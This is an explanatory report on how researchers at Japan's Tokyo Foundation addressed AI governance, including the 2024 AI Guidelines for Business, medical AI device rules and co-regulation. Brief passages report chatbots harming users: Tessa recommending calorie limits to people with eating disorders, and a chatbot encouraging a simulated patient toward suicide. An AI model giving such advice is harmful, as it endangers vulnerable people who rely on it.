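# The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research on Japan's soft-law approach to AI regulation

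## What is the Tokyo Foundation, and who there has worked on AI rules?

The Tokyo Foundation is a private, nonprofit think tank that studies public policy in Japan. From 2018 to 2025 it was called the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, and during that time a handful of its researchers wrote and lectured about how Japan should govern artificial intelligence. Japan has relied mostly on guidelines, which carry no penalties for companies that don't follow them. Even the AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed in May 2025, contains no penalties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, is binding and includes fines. Some of the Foundation's researchers commented on the Japanese approach from outside government, while others chaired government councils on AI.

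The organisation began on 1 July 1997 as the Global Foundation for Research and Scholarship, with donations from the Japanese Shipbuilding Industry Foundation (now the Nippon Foundation) and the boat-racing industry, which earns its money from legal betting. According to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Organization* page, its net worth in March 2022 was about 66.9 billion yen, more than thirty times its fiscal 2022 operating budget of just under 2 billion yen. That probably leaves it less dependent on government contracts than many Japanese think tanks. It does have ties to its founder, the Nippon Foundation, whose president was one of its five trustees in January 2024 and whose chairman was its honorary chair.

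The organisation became the Tokyo Foundation in May 1999. It added "for Policy Research" to its name in 2018. The change took effect on 26 March according to the Tokyo Foundation's *Notice of Name Change*, although the Foundation has elsewhere dated it to February. It returned to the shorter name on 1 April 2025, as the Sylff Association's *A New Start for the Tokyo Foundation* (2025) announced. Sylff is the Foundation's international fellowship programme.

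In October 2021 the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research began running its research through programmes, which are small teams with one principal investigator and usually a few co-investigators. Yuichiro Anzai, then chief executive, counted 28 programmes in his speech *A New Vision for the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research* (2022), and the Foundation's *Our Research Programs* (2023) put the number at about thirty, in five domains. The work on AI came from the digital transformation, science and technology, and health domains. Programmes have end dates, and many of the researchers have their main jobs at universities, so the Foundation's work on a subject can end when a programme does, and something like this happened with AI. Since the renaming, the Tokyo Foundation has organised its research around three themes that start from Japan's shrinking population, and AI is not one of them. In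 2025 it invited outside researchers to apply for projects running to March 2027, again on population and sustainability, according to a funding notice that Chiba University circulated.

### Soft law, hard law and co-regulation

Hard law consists of binding rules that authorities or courts can enforce, such as a speed limit backed by fines. Soft law consists of guidelines, principles and codes that a state issues or endorses but cannot enforce with penalties, such as a health ministry's advice on how much salt to eat. Under co-regulation, industry writes the detailed rules and the state gives them a legal basis or supervises them. The label on a Japanese milk carton, for example, follows a code that dairy companies drew up and government agencies certified.

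These terms describe individual rules better than whole countries. A Japanese company that follows no AI guidelines must still obey privacy and copyright law. According to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, an outside analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Japan uses non-binding guidelines for AI in general but reviews its binding rules in fields such as driving, finance and medicine, where a malfunction can do serious harm. For instance, reforms to road safety rules opened public roads to unmanned vehicles in 2020.

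CSIS suggests that Japan preferred soft law for the rest because its public worries less than Western publics about future AI threatening humanity, and because precautionary rules are hard to enact in Japan and too rigid for a fast-moving technology. Another reason is that companies wanted it. In May 2021 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave a Cabinet Office council a digest of industry and consumer views, which Osamu Sudoh, the council's chair, reproduced at the Foundation ten months later in *CPS/DXの展開とELSIの在り方* (Sudoh 2022). According to the digest, most industry bodies and companies broadly favoured soft law. They accepted binding rules for high-risk uses in theory but wanted the government to choose the targets with care. They also asked for guidelines that would connect abstract principles to daily practice without becoming checklists, though the 2024 guidelines included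 a checklist in the annex. Consumers, by METI's account, felt a vague unease about AI and may not have understood it well.

The ministry's digest gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence of how strongly anyone held these views, but industry's preference is clear enough. CSIS also sees weaknesses in the approach, since guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms and malicious actors will not follow them. CSIS thinks it may still work in Japan because most businesses there accept official norms even without a legal duty.

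Japan's own path began in 2016, when it hosted the G7 and proposed draft guidelines for AI research and development at a ministers' meeting in Takamatsu. *AI ガバナンス協調への道筋* (2023), from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, traces the international discussion that led to the OECD's AI principles back to that proposal. In March 2019, the Cabinet Office council published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven broad principles that range from privacy and security to fair competition and innovation. In May 2023, again as G7 host, Japan helped launch the Hiroshima AI Process, which by December had produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

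### The researchers and their programmes

Sudoh is the person closest to this history. He trained as an economist and became a professor of informatics, first at the University of Tokyo and then at Chuo University. He joined the Foundation as a research director in October 2021 to lead its programme on digital transformation. Tokyo Foundation's *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Japanese Social Structure*, which describes the programme, says Japan lags far behind the United States, China and Britain in generative AI. This was the programme's main concern, and the team's task was to propose a new AI strategy. The programme dealt with rules mainly as security and personal data policy. It ended with fiscal 2023, according to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *須藤 修* profile, though Sudoh kept his title for another year.

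Takuho Mitsunaga, a senior fellow in the same programme, came to AI from computer security. Before his post at Toyo University, he analysed targeted attacks at JPCERT/CC, a centre that responds to security incidents, according to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Takuho Mitsunaga* page. His February 2024 webinar talk, *DX実現に向けた安全安心なAI利用について*, began with biased training data, leaks of private data, and attacks that deceive a model. In one such attack, adding noise invisible to people makes a classifier mistake a photograph of a panda for a gibbon. He then turned to governance. He wanted people to decide which tasks to hand to AI and which to supervise closely, and he expected companies to involve outside parties when judging the effects.

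Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor of law and politics at the University of Tokyo, led the programme on science and technology policy. Akio Kurokawa, who lectures on health innovation at Kanagawa University of Human Services, was one of his co-investigators. According to the Tokyo Foundation's *Reconstructing the Science and Technology Policy System*, they studied how ministries, companies and other bodies divide the work of science policy, and which instruments they use. AI was not their main subject. They used medicine as a case study of the relation between state and industry, which led them to the delay between a new technology and the rules that fit it. The programme ended in 2024, and Shiroyama then led a follow-up on training people who can link research policy with other ministries' policies and with ethical and legal questions.

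The health work has a similar history. In 2023 Takanori Fujita, a senior fellow, was a co-investigator in Kohei Onozaki's programme on health system innovation. By July 2024 he led his own programme, which trains people to bring digital medicine into local communities. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *研究内容のご紹介* (2024) sets out a plan to keep health data in decentralised systems, regulate at the "exit" (how people use data, more than how they collect it), and try out generative AI with cities and prefectures.

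Anzai, a cognitive scientist and former president of Keio University, took charge of the research division in December 2020 and oversaw the reorganisation that created all these teams. He did not run an AI programme.

### Seats on government councils

Sudoh had advised the government for years before he came to the Foundation. He had chaired the Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert body at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), since October 2016, and the Cabinet Office council on human-centric AI principles since May 2018. The opening slide of his March 2025 talk on advanced generative AI and training, *先進的生成AIシステムとAI人材育成*, still listed both posts beside his Foundation title. The MIC conference is the more relevant post here because it contributed to the AI Guidelines for Business, the non-binding guidelines that MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry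 (METI) issued in April 2024. The ministries used it as one of their forums for collecting the views of industry, academia and civil society. Their overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), names Sudoh as the conference's chair and Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo as chair of METI's parallel committee.

Anzai's role was in AI strategy. In April 2016, Shinzo Abe's government set up the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, later the AI Strategy Implementation Council, with Anzai as chair. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's profile *安西祐一郎* lists this chairmanship as a current post alongside his new one at the Foundation.

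The chair of a council hears what ministries plan and what companies object to, and can explain why a text came out as it did. Anzai said in 2022 that government think tanks tend to know the policy process in their field, and that the more independent a think tank tries to be, the harder it is to keep up. His solution was to recruit and train independent researchers devoted to the country's future. A think tank can get the same knowledge faster by appointing people who already sit on the councils.

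Sudoh had a part in the guidelines he presents, which went through a forum he chaired, so his account is not an outside assessment. It may well be more accurate than anyone else's. But his approval is weak evidence that the guidelines are good, because someone in his position would be expected to approve of them whatever their quality. Criticism from him would count for more than the same criticism from a stranger. None of this depends on suspecting his motives, and he disclosed his posts on his slides.

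Access did not prevent criticism either. In the same speech, Anzai complained that Japan depended on other countries for chips, trained too few people in computer science and rushed for short-term results in AI. These complaints were about investment and skills, though, not about whether guidelines are enough.

Shiroyama, Kishimoto and colleagues (2024) examine a related problem in industry in *社会課題対応のための科学技術政策システムの再構築*. They argue that government alone cannot know enough to regulate a fast-moving field, so the companies and researchers subject to the rules have to supply information and help define the problems. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a few interested parties bend the rules to their own advantage. To prevent this, they propose "responsible lobbying", in which the regulated take part transparently and argue from the public interest. Their proposal is aimed at companies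 and laboratories, but a think tank with council chairs on its staff is in much the same position, and the demand for transparency applies to it too.

### What they published

The Tokyo Foundation lists only nine items on AI in English, one of which is Anzai's speech. Three are about medicine: a two-part article on whether Japan's regulators can keep pace with medical AI, and a set of proposals on generative AI in the medical field. The others cover work, schools, democracy and company policy on digital and green transformation. The foundation has published more in Japanese, but much of that is slides. For example, in *日本におけるDXの社会的インパクトに関する研究*, from the digital transformation team's webinar for fiscal 2023, Sudoh announced talks on a local trial of generative AI, the ethical and legal issues of using it, and public attitudes to remote biometric identification. Slides keep a speaker's headings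 and sources but omit most of the reasoning, so a position based only on slides is less certain than one from a full article.

Most of this material also predates the AI Promotion Act. Sudoh's programme and Shiroyama's first one had both ended more than a year before parliament passed the Act.

Unless a document says otherwise, its views belong to the people who signed it. The Foundation issues its "Policy Research" reports in its own name, including the March 2024 report from Shiroyama's team. Even in that report, the first chapter, which ends with recommendations, names Shiroyama as its author. Articles and slide decks are even further from an institutional position. The Foundation's copyright line at the foot of Mitsunaga's slides means that it owns them, but doesn't mean that it agrees with them.

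## How do Japan's AI guidelines for business work, and how did the Foundation present them?

On 23 August 2024, four months after METI and MIC issued the AI Guidelines for Business, Yusuke Iino explained them at a Foundation webinar. Iino coordinated international work on governance strategy at METI and spoke for the ministry, so the audience heard the official account. Much of his slide deck, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024), appears almost unchanged in the ministries' summary of the current version, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026). The Foundation's own researchers gave their views on AI governance in other talks, in less detail.

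### One set of guidelines instead of three

Before 2024, companies that wanted official advice on AI had to read three documents. MIC had published draft guidelines for developing AI in 2017 and guidelines for using it in 2019, and METI had published governance guidelines, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022. The two ministries merged and revised all three, kept the Social Principles of 2019 as the base, and added ideas from the OECD, the EU and the United States.

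In the current main text, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026), the ministries explain why they chose soft law. They say that Japan's shrinking workforce makes AI necessary, that legislation lags behind the technology, and that detailed rules of conduct could hold back innovation. They therefore set goals and leave the means to companies. For instance, they say companies should ensure that their training data is accurate, but don't specify how accurate.

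The guidelines divide businesses into three roles. A developer builds an AI system, a provider puts it into a product or service, and a user works with it in the course of business. One company can have several roles at once. People who use AI privately or are affected by it have no duties under the guidelines, although businesses should take measures on their behalf.

The same ten principles apply to all three roles. Companies should act on seven themselves: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. They should work with the rest of society on the other three, which are education, fair competition and innovation. How much a company does should depend on how likely and how serious the harm is, and the ministries also take the company's resources into account. Considering resources is reasonable for a small firm, but any firm could use it as an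 excuse to do less.

For advanced AI, meaning the most capable foundation models and generative systems, version 1.0 added twelve items from the Hiroshima AI Process. They include testing a system before release, watching for misuse afterwards, publishing the system's limits, sharing information about incidents, and marking AI-generated content where technically possible. Parts of the first eleven items apply only to developers of advanced AI. The twelfth, on promoting responsible use, applies to every business that handles advanced AI.

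To apply the guidelines, a company first uses a checklist that summarises the main text to see how far it already follows them. Companies that deal with advanced AI also fill in an additional checklist. A worksheet then helps the company decide what to do about each point. The company names a person in charge before it starts, adapts the worksheet to its own business and enters a date for the next review. The checklist and worksheet are for the company's own use.

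The ministries do warn that a company may lose business if society judges its efforts inadequate. This warning can only work if customers find out what the company did, and they can't learn that from a checklist in the company's own files.

### The agile governance cycle

The ministries want companies to practise agile governance because they expect the technology, its risks and even the goals of governance to keep changing. A company goes through five steps:

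1. It analyses the benefits and risks of the AI system, including whether the public accepts such systems and how much experience the company has with AI.
2. It decides whether to go ahead at all. If so, it sets goals, usually in an AI policy that fits its wider business aims.
3. It designs a management system, meaning the people and procedures that will meet those goals.
4. It operates that system, and tells outsiders what its goals are and how well it is meeting them.
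5. It evaluates whether the management system works and improves it.

When regulations or other outside conditions change, the company returns to the first step and revises its goals if necessary. The ministries give senior managers the main responsibility and ask them to treat the expense as an investment.

Iino's slides include the example of a cancer-detection system. It combines a patient's medical history and genetic information with endoscope images, and highlights areas likely to be cancerous during the examination. The doctor looks at the highlighted image and makes the judgement. Under the guidelines, the company's AI division is the developer and its medical IT division is the provider. The hospital, through its systems and gastroenterology departments, is the user, and the patient has none of these roles.

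Suppose the hospital buys new endoscopes whose images differ slightly in colour from the training data, and the system begins to miss cancers. According to a passage Iino showed from the guidelines' annex, developers should expect accuracy to fall and set a minimum level in advance. In setting that level, they should consider how large and how frequent the harm could be, what the technology can do, and the cost of maintaining accuracy.

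In its risk analysis, the AI division recognises that accuracy may fall and that a missed cancer can kill. It sets the goal that the system highlight at least 90 of every 100 cancers. (The number is invented, since the guidelines contain none.) When the company designs its procedures, the AI division warns the medical IT division that performance may change. The medical IT division passes the warning on and checks that the hospital's equipment matches what the developers assumed. During operation, the hospital reports the new endoscopes. In the evaluation, the hospital and the company compare the highlighted areas with biopsy results and find that the system now catches only 84 in 100. The AI division retrains it on images from the new endoscopes, and the next risk analysis includes changes of equipment.

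This can go wrong at every step. The hospital has the biopsy results, and comparing them with the AI's output takes staff time. If nobody compares them, the company may never learn that accuracy has fallen, and the doctors may keep trusting the highlights. The company could have set its minimum at 80, in which case 84 would count as a success. Or it could put off retraining because of the cost. The guidelines don't give METI or MIC the power to order anyone to complete any of these steps.

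Other rules can fill part of the gap. The ministries recommend that businesses settle in contracts who is responsible for what, and a hospital could write the minimum accuracy into its purchase contract, which a court could enforce. Software that helps diagnose cancer would probably also count as a medical device, so binding law would apply to it. The guidelines matter more for another of Iino's examples, a system that helps recruiters screen job applications, because no comparable approval procedure applies to it. Even for medicine, *Three proposals for the use of generative AI in the medical field* (2024), which the Foundation published less than two months after the webinar, called for "appropriate regulations".

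### The health industry's own guides

Guidelines for every industry can't specify exactly what the maker of a health app should check, and industry bodies have supplied some of that detail. At the same webinar, AI consultant Hiroaki Kakizaki presented a voluntary guide to generative AI for health businesses, of which he was the main author. The Japan Digital Health Alliance, a group of about 100 drug makers, device makers, technology firms and start-ups, had published it in January 2024, three months before the government's guidelines came out. The ministries then listed it in their guidelines as an industry-specific example. Shimazu, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to the Utilization of Generative AI for Healthcare Providers*, explain that health businesses need separate rules because they handle more sensitive personal information than others and because unreliable information can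 do people more harm.

Kakizaki (2024), in *JaDHAガイドラインと事業者側の実態*, identified five issues specific to medicine. Errors and bias can come from a model's training data, and also from data the company adds later. The company has to find a way to evaluate the language model for medical use, inform its customers properly and give them suitable contracts, and judge whether its product is legally a medical device. Which rules apply depends on this last point, because the alliance's working group deals only with services that are not medical devices, according to IPA (2025), a government agency for information technology. The cancer system on Iino's slides would probably fall outside the guide.

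Kakizaki acknowledged that hospitals and businesses were making little use of generative AI in 2024. He blamed its dependence on cloud services, the limits of the models and, probably most of all, the difficulty of making money from it. He did not list regulation as a cause. The ministries chose soft law partly because they feared that detailed rules would slow innovation. His explanation doesn't support that fear, but it doesn't refute it either, because Japan had few detailed rules that could have slowed adoption.

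According to a 2026 article in the medical imaging magazine Innervision, many health workers were using generative AI on their own initiative, but few medical institutions had set rules for it and adopted it in earnest. By then the sector had at least two voluntary guides, one from the alliance and one from a research association for medical AI platforms. The article gives no figures, but it suggests that most hospitals had not turned the guides into rules of their own.

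The Foundation returned to the subject on 16 June 2026, when Mamu Inoue and Masahiro Kazama of the health technology company Ubie presented a newer guide, the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, had published it in April 2026. The guide grew out of the alliance's work, which began in July 2023 according to another article in Innervision (2026) by a Ubie employee. Ubie also led the group that wrote the guide, as Inoue and Kazama (2026) note in *ヘルスケアSWG活動報告*, so they were presenting their own work.

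The guide described in their slides, *AISI『ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイド』の策定とその意義* (2026), is for companies that build products on an existing language model. It covers only text-based products that are not medical devices. Examples are a chatbot that gives health advice and a tool that helps doctors write up records. The guide combines ten things to evaluate, such as privacy and data quality, with five phases of a product's life.

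To address harmful output, for example, the company defines in the design phase which outputs would be harmful and how much risk it will accept. When it chooses a model, it checks how well the candidates avoid such outputs. It then builds several layers of protection into the product, tests them and keeps monitoring after launch. The speakers illustrated the danger with Tessa, an American chatbot for people with eating disorders, whose operators withdrew it in 2023 after it recommended calorie limits and ways to lose weight.

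This is much closer to a usable procedure than the general guidelines. The AI Safety Institute designed it for companies with few specialists. The institute also published parts of it in a format that companies can load into an AI service, with sample prompts for carrying out the evaluation.

Inoue and Kazama argued that excessive regulation would upset the balance between innovation and safety, and that industry should act voluntarily and work with regulators on the rules. Ubie offers generative AI to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in light regulation. But the speakers also planned to study a certification scheme, or a way to build the guide into existing schemes. If the state backed such a certificate, the arrangement would become co-regulation, and hospitals could demand the certificate before buying a product.

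### What Sudoh and Mitsunaga added

Sudoh, who chaired the MIC conference that contributed to the guidelines, was discussing agile governance before they existed. In *これからのデジタルトランスフォーメーション政策と空間変容*, symposium slides from about 2022, he said his programme hoped to propose a form of agile digital governance. He also cited a conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, who recommended finding new paths by trial and error. The slides don't specify who would review the goals, how often, or what would happen if a company skipped the review.

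Sudoh also asked whether the EU's proposed AI law could coexist with Web3.0, meaning internet services that run on blockchains without central control. The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk and set rules for each. Sudoh didn't answer the question on his slides, but one clear difficulty is that a regulator needs somebody to hold responsible, and a decentralised service may have no operator. Soft law has the same problem, because it also needs somebody to fill in the checklist.

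Mitsunaga's talk on AI security in February 2024 provides a better argument for regular review, although he didn't present it as one. He described how researchers had altered a stop sign so that an image classifier took it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, and had fooled a Tesla by projecting a human figure in front of it. Developers can train their models on such manipulated images, but attackers then look for new manipulations. A security standard that never changed would soon be out of date. The ministries likewise tell companies in the guidelines to accept that they can't remove every such weakness.

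Mitsunaga wanted people to keep checking data and algorithms for bias, but noted that people are biased too, often without knowing it. The cancer system has a similar problem with human oversight, since a doctor who has come to rely on the highlighted areas is a poor safeguard against errors in them. As an example of involving outside parties, Mitsunaga cited Allied Irish Banks, which worked with the consultancy Accenture to examine the fairness of its algorithms, using methods Accenture had developed with the Alan Turing Institute.

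### What changed in version 1.2

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and have revised them about once a year, releasing version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Version 1.2, the first since parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, mentions the Act and the Appropriateness Guidelines that the government adopted under it, but is still non-binding.

The new version adds definitions of AI agents, which sense their environment and act autonomously to reach a goal, and physical AI, which takes in information through sensors and acts on the real world through motors and other machinery. It keeps the three business roles, though the ministries acknowledge that these may shift as AI systems become more varied.

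The ministries also made the wording on the Hiroshima AI Process broader and weaker. Previously, businesses involved with advanced AI "should comply" with the twelve items. Now all businesses involved with AI should act in line with them, as far as they apply. The wording on the Hiroshima code of conduct changed more. Under the old wording, developers of advanced AI should comply with the code, while under the new wording it is only desirable for them to refer to it. Neither version was enforceable, but it is now harder to say that a developer that ignores the code falls short of the guidelines.

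Developers that do follow the code are expected to join a reporting scheme that the G7 agreed on with help from the OECD. Under the scheme, which began in February 2025, they answer questions about their own practices and the OECD publishes the answers. By March 2026, 25 organisations had done so, including nine Japanese companies. Customers and competitors can read these answers, unlike a checklist kept in a company's files.

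## Did the Foundation's researchers think guidelines were enough for medical AI?

The Foundation's researchers who wrote about medical AI did not think guidelines were enough. In October 2024, a team there argued that Japan's guidelines could not protect patients well enough because nobody could enforce them. But more than two years earlier, their colleague Akio Kurokawa had described how binding rules can also fail, by arriving years after the technology. Medicine is useful for comparing the two problems because Japan has binding law for medical devices and mostly guidelines for other health software.

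### How the device rules fell behind

Kurokawa, who worked on Shiroyama's science policy programme, set out the history in a two-part article, *Delivering on the Promise of Medical AI* (2022). The article discusses regulatory lag, the delay between the arrival of a technology and the rules or approval procedures that fit it. The English version has no byline, but Kurokawa cites the article as his own in the programme's 2024 report.

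Japanese device law assumed that medical software would work as designed until someone deliberately changed it. Software that uses machine learning may keep learning from hospital data, so its performance can change after approval. Performance should usually improve, but it may get worse, and neither the developer nor the regulator can predict exactly how it will change. Under the old rules, a company needed a new approval whenever performance changed. If a program for finding tumours on X-rays had learned from each week's images, its maker would have needed a new approval every week.

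The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews drugs and devices for the health ministry, noticed the problem early. Kurokawa compares its progress with that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Date | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | The health ministry issues guidance on reviewing diagnostic software | |
| December 2016 | Regulators meet makers of imaging equipment to discuss AI | |
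| December 2017 | Outside experts advising the PMDA report on the problems of AI devices | |
| March 2019 | A national research institute proposes criteria for evaluating AI in imaging | |
| April 2019 | | The FDA publishes a proposal for software that changes after approval |
| November 2019 | Parliament passes a revised device law | |
| February 2020 | | The FDA authorises the first product under its new approach |
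| September 2020 | The new review procedure takes effect | |

Under the Japanese procedure, a company submits a plan for how its product will change, and the regulator checks it in advance. The company then only has to notify the regulator of changes that stay within the plan.

Japan started before the United States but finished seven months after it. Kurokawa doesn't make much of the gap, and he thinks the FDA struggled just as much. Until February 2020 the FDA had authorised only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. That month it authorised a product that guides users through a heart ultrasound. The product came with an approved plan for future changes and did not relearn freely in hospitals, so Kurokawa goes too far in calling it "adaptive", meaning that it learns in use. Both countries had arrived at much the same solution.

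The more important difference in the second part of Kurokawa's article is that the FDA also wanted to examine how manufacturers work. "Good machine learning practice," as the FDA calls it, covers how a company selects data, trains and tests a model, and monitors it in use. In October 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles for this practice. The principles are themselves soft law, but the agencies that issued them can refuse to approve a product.

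### Why the rules were late, and what Kurokawa proposed

Regulators who write rules before any product exists spend scarce staff time on something that may never reach the market, but if they wait until they know what the products will look like, they are already late.

Kurokawa thinks the way Japan divides the work made this worse. The health ministry is supposed to make policy and the PMDA to carry it out, but here the PMDA took the lead. He writes that this was most likely because the ministry had plenty of technical officers but nobody who could design a framework for such an unfamiliar technology. The PMDA couldn't do serious research itself, so it relied on university experts. Its reviewers were used to applying fixed criteria, but there were none for AI. The companies building the products got a few meetings and hearings, but Kurokawa found no sign that these had any effect.

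He proposed letting companies help write and revise the rules, because they know the most about what is new in their products. He cited regenerative medicine (treatments made from living cells), where an industry forum and an academic society had helped create a separate legal framework. He also wanted protection for the companies' intellectual property, and controls to stop them from lowering the standard of evidence for safety or effectiveness.

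Kurokawa corrected part of this account in his chapter of the March 2024 report by Shiroyama and colleagues. The idea of approving a plan for future changes had come from the device industry, so companies had more influence than he allowed in 2022. The correction helps his argument, since the industry's proposal removed the main obstacle. But companies would naturally ask for a procedure that spares them repeated approvals, and their success doesn't show that they would be equally helpful in writing rules that cost them money. Kurokawa recognises this danger and cites a critical study of Japan's electric utilities, which knew more than the government that was supposed to regulate them and ended up capturing it.

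His precedent also looks weaker now. The reforms in regenerative medicine allowed conditional approval, under which a company can sell a treatment before fully confirming its benefits. HeartSheet, a sheet of muscle cells for patients with heart failure, was one of the first products approved this way. In July 2024, four months after the report came out, a health ministry panel concluded that the company's later data did not show that HeartSheet worked. Rules that industry helped to shape had given patients early access to a treatment whose benefits were still unconfirmed almost nine years later.

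The 2024 chapter also makes the contrast between soft and hard law less clear. Much of what device makers follow is in ministry notices about evaluation criteria, which have no legal force. Companies presumably still follow them because they need the regulator's approval to sell their devices. Makers of health apps that need no approval don't have this reason to follow guidelines.

### The case for going beyond guidelines

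The Foundation published *Three proposals for the use of generative AI in the medical field* on 9 October 2024. The English page names no author, but the paper came from Takanori Fujita's programme on digital medicine. Fujita studied both medicine and law at the University of Tokyo, according to the Foundation's *Takanori Fujita* page. The programme's final report, *地域に根ざした医療DXの実装に向けた人材開発に関する政策提言*, by Fujita, Kubota, Sato and colleagues, covers the year to March 2025 and repeats the paper's argument almost word for word.

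The first two proposals were to promote successful uses of generative AI, such as drafting medical records, and to share staff and systems between regions that can't afford their own. The third was about regulation. The team argued that excessive regulation might hinder innovation, since generative AI was not yet widespread in Japanese medicine. But it also argued that nobody could enforce guidelines like Japan's, and that the risks to patients made some regulation essential.

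The team offered little evidence that rules would reduce adoption. It cited a January 2024 survey showing that adoption was already low, but that doesn't show how rules would affect it, and they might increase it. According to the 2026 article in Innervision, more than 70% of Japanese hospitals were losing money, few uses of generative AI helped their finances, and hospital managers tended to exaggerate its risks. A manager who is afraid of being blamed for a chatbot's mistake might be more willing to buy one if the law made clear who was responsible.

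The team followed guidance from the World Health Organization in wanting rules at three levels. It wanted the government to reconsider how AI fits into the laws on devices, medical care and doctors. Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners Act reserves medical practice for doctors, and the official position has been that AI assists a doctor, who makes the decision and takes responsibility for it. The team thought this position would no longer hold. It also wanted the government to decide whether developers could train models on public health databases.

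Businesses already had a voluntary guide that the digital health industry issued in January 2024. The team hoped to see it reviewed and turned into co-regulation ("joint regulation" in the English text).

For users, the team rejected bans on ChatGPT, which many organisations had tried, because such bans are impossible to enforce. Patients also use these tools at home, where a hospital's policy doesn't apply. The team instead wanted rules that promote safe use and protect patients who might act on wrong information.

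It did not specify which duties should be binding, who would enforce them or what the penalties would be. The final report is more specific in saying that doctors or care professionals should have to make the final check when AI is used in medicine or care. But Fujita and his colleagues put this duty in a passage that calls for a new guideline, and unless a law backs it, a duty in a guideline has the weakness they had complained about.

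### The comparison with Europe and Britain

The team placed the EU at the hard-law end of the range and Britain and Japan at the soft-law end. Britain had chosen five general principles for AI, including safety, fairness and accountability, instead of a general AI law. But the team pointed out that the EU also uses co-regulation. Companies can show that they comply with many of the AI Act's requirements by following technical standards that industry helps to write.

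The team also warned that strict rules might reach Japan whatever its government preferred. The EU's data protection law had influenced rules around the world, an example of the Brussels effect, and the AI Act might do the same. This is plausible for products sold in many countries. A Japanese firm that exports diagnostic software to Germany has to meet EU rules there and may not want to build a second version for Japan. But the maker of a Japanese-language chatbot for patients in Nagano has no European customers and can ignore EU rules. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strongest for devices, which Japanese law already regulates, and weakest for the health apps that are subject only to guidelines.

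In their final report, Fujita and his colleagues recommend aligning Japan's definitions of personal data with the EU's and creating a counterpart to the European Health Data Space, the EU's new system for sharing health records, so that Japan and Europe can exchange data.

In the October 2024 paper, the team wrongly wrote that Britain had enacted an AI (Regulation) Act in March 2024 and established an AI Authority. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, had introduced a bill with that name. The Lords debated it in March and passed it in May, but it lapsed the same month when the parliamentary session ended before the general election. The copyright duty that the team attributed to the Act never became law. The correction strengthens the team's description of Britain as a soft-law country.

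The team also described high-risk AI as prohibited by the EU's AI Act, with exceptions for medicine. The Act actually prohibits a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and permits high-risk systems that meet its requirements on matters like risk management, data quality and human oversight. Software that needs an outside assessment under EU medical device law is generally high-risk. A reader of the paper could easily conclude, wrongly, that Europe bans diagnostic AI by default.

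The team described a California bill on advanced AI as still under consideration, but Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it on 29 September, ten days before the paper appeared. The latest event in the paper was on 2 August, so the team had probably finished writing before the veto.

### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice

The team illustrated the risk to patients with a 2022 report of a chatbot that encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide. A more ordinary mistake is a better test of what the different kinds of rules can do. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a health company's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot says yes, but the two drugs together can cause serious internal bleeding.

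Under guidelines, the company would be expected to test for harmful answers before launch and to keep watching for them afterwards. A careful company would probably catch this one, because drug interactions are an obvious thing to test. If the company skips the test, no ministry can use the guidelines to fine it or take the chatbot off the market. The guidelines might still matter in court. Fujita and his colleagues note that clinical guidelines have no legal force in Japan either, but courts refer to them as the standard of care in malpractice cases. A judge might use an AI guideline the same way, which could help the woman get compensation, but only after she has been harmed.

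Device law could stop the chatbot from reaching her, but only if the chatbot counts as a medical device. According to Kurokawa's article, software counts if its maker intends it for use as a medical device and a malfunction could affect the user's life or health. A company that sells its chatbot as a tool for checking a patient's medicines would probably need approval. If it sold the same chatbot as a source of general health information, it might not, and the maker of a general assistant such as ChatGPT almost certainly wouldn't. The woman could ask any of the three her question and get the same wrong answer. No doctor is involved in these conversations to correct the mistake, so the old idea of AI as a doctor's assistant helps little here.

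Under co-regulation, the state could require every company that offers a health chatbot to follow an approved industry code, and let a ministry act against those that don't. The code could include a test for common drug interactions, and industry could add new tests without waiting for parliament. The October 2024 paper also suggests learning from the advertising rules for health foods and cosmetics. A Japanese cosmetics company can advertise only the effects on an official list. With a similar list for chatbots, a company could promise general information but would need device approval before promising to check anyone's medicines.

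This seems the most promising of the three for the woman's case, but companies would be writing the tests they have to pass. The state would also have to bind companies outside the industry group, including foreign ones, or patients could get the bad advice from them.

### Would binding rules be out of date too?

The obvious objection to making any of this binding comes from Kurokawa's history of the device rules. Developers update language models often. If the law treated every update as a new product, a company that found the ibuprofen mistake might have to wait for approval before correcting it, which would prolong the danger to patients.

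This is a good argument against rules that assume a product will stay the same. It's much weaker against duties to report serious injuries or to name someone responsible for the product, since those don't go out of date when the model changes. Kurokawa never proposed abandoning approval for AI devices, and Japan solved the problem he described with another binding procedure.

Slow rules cause a different problem outside medical device law. In the 2024 report, Kurokawa explains that new medical products are illegal until the regulator approves them, so slow rules keep useful products away from patients. Most other products are legal until somebody restricts them, so slow rules allow harm to spread, as they did with industrial pollution during Japan's years of rapid growth. A health chatbot that isn't a medical device is legal by default in the same way, so people go on using it while the government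 waits for a better rule.

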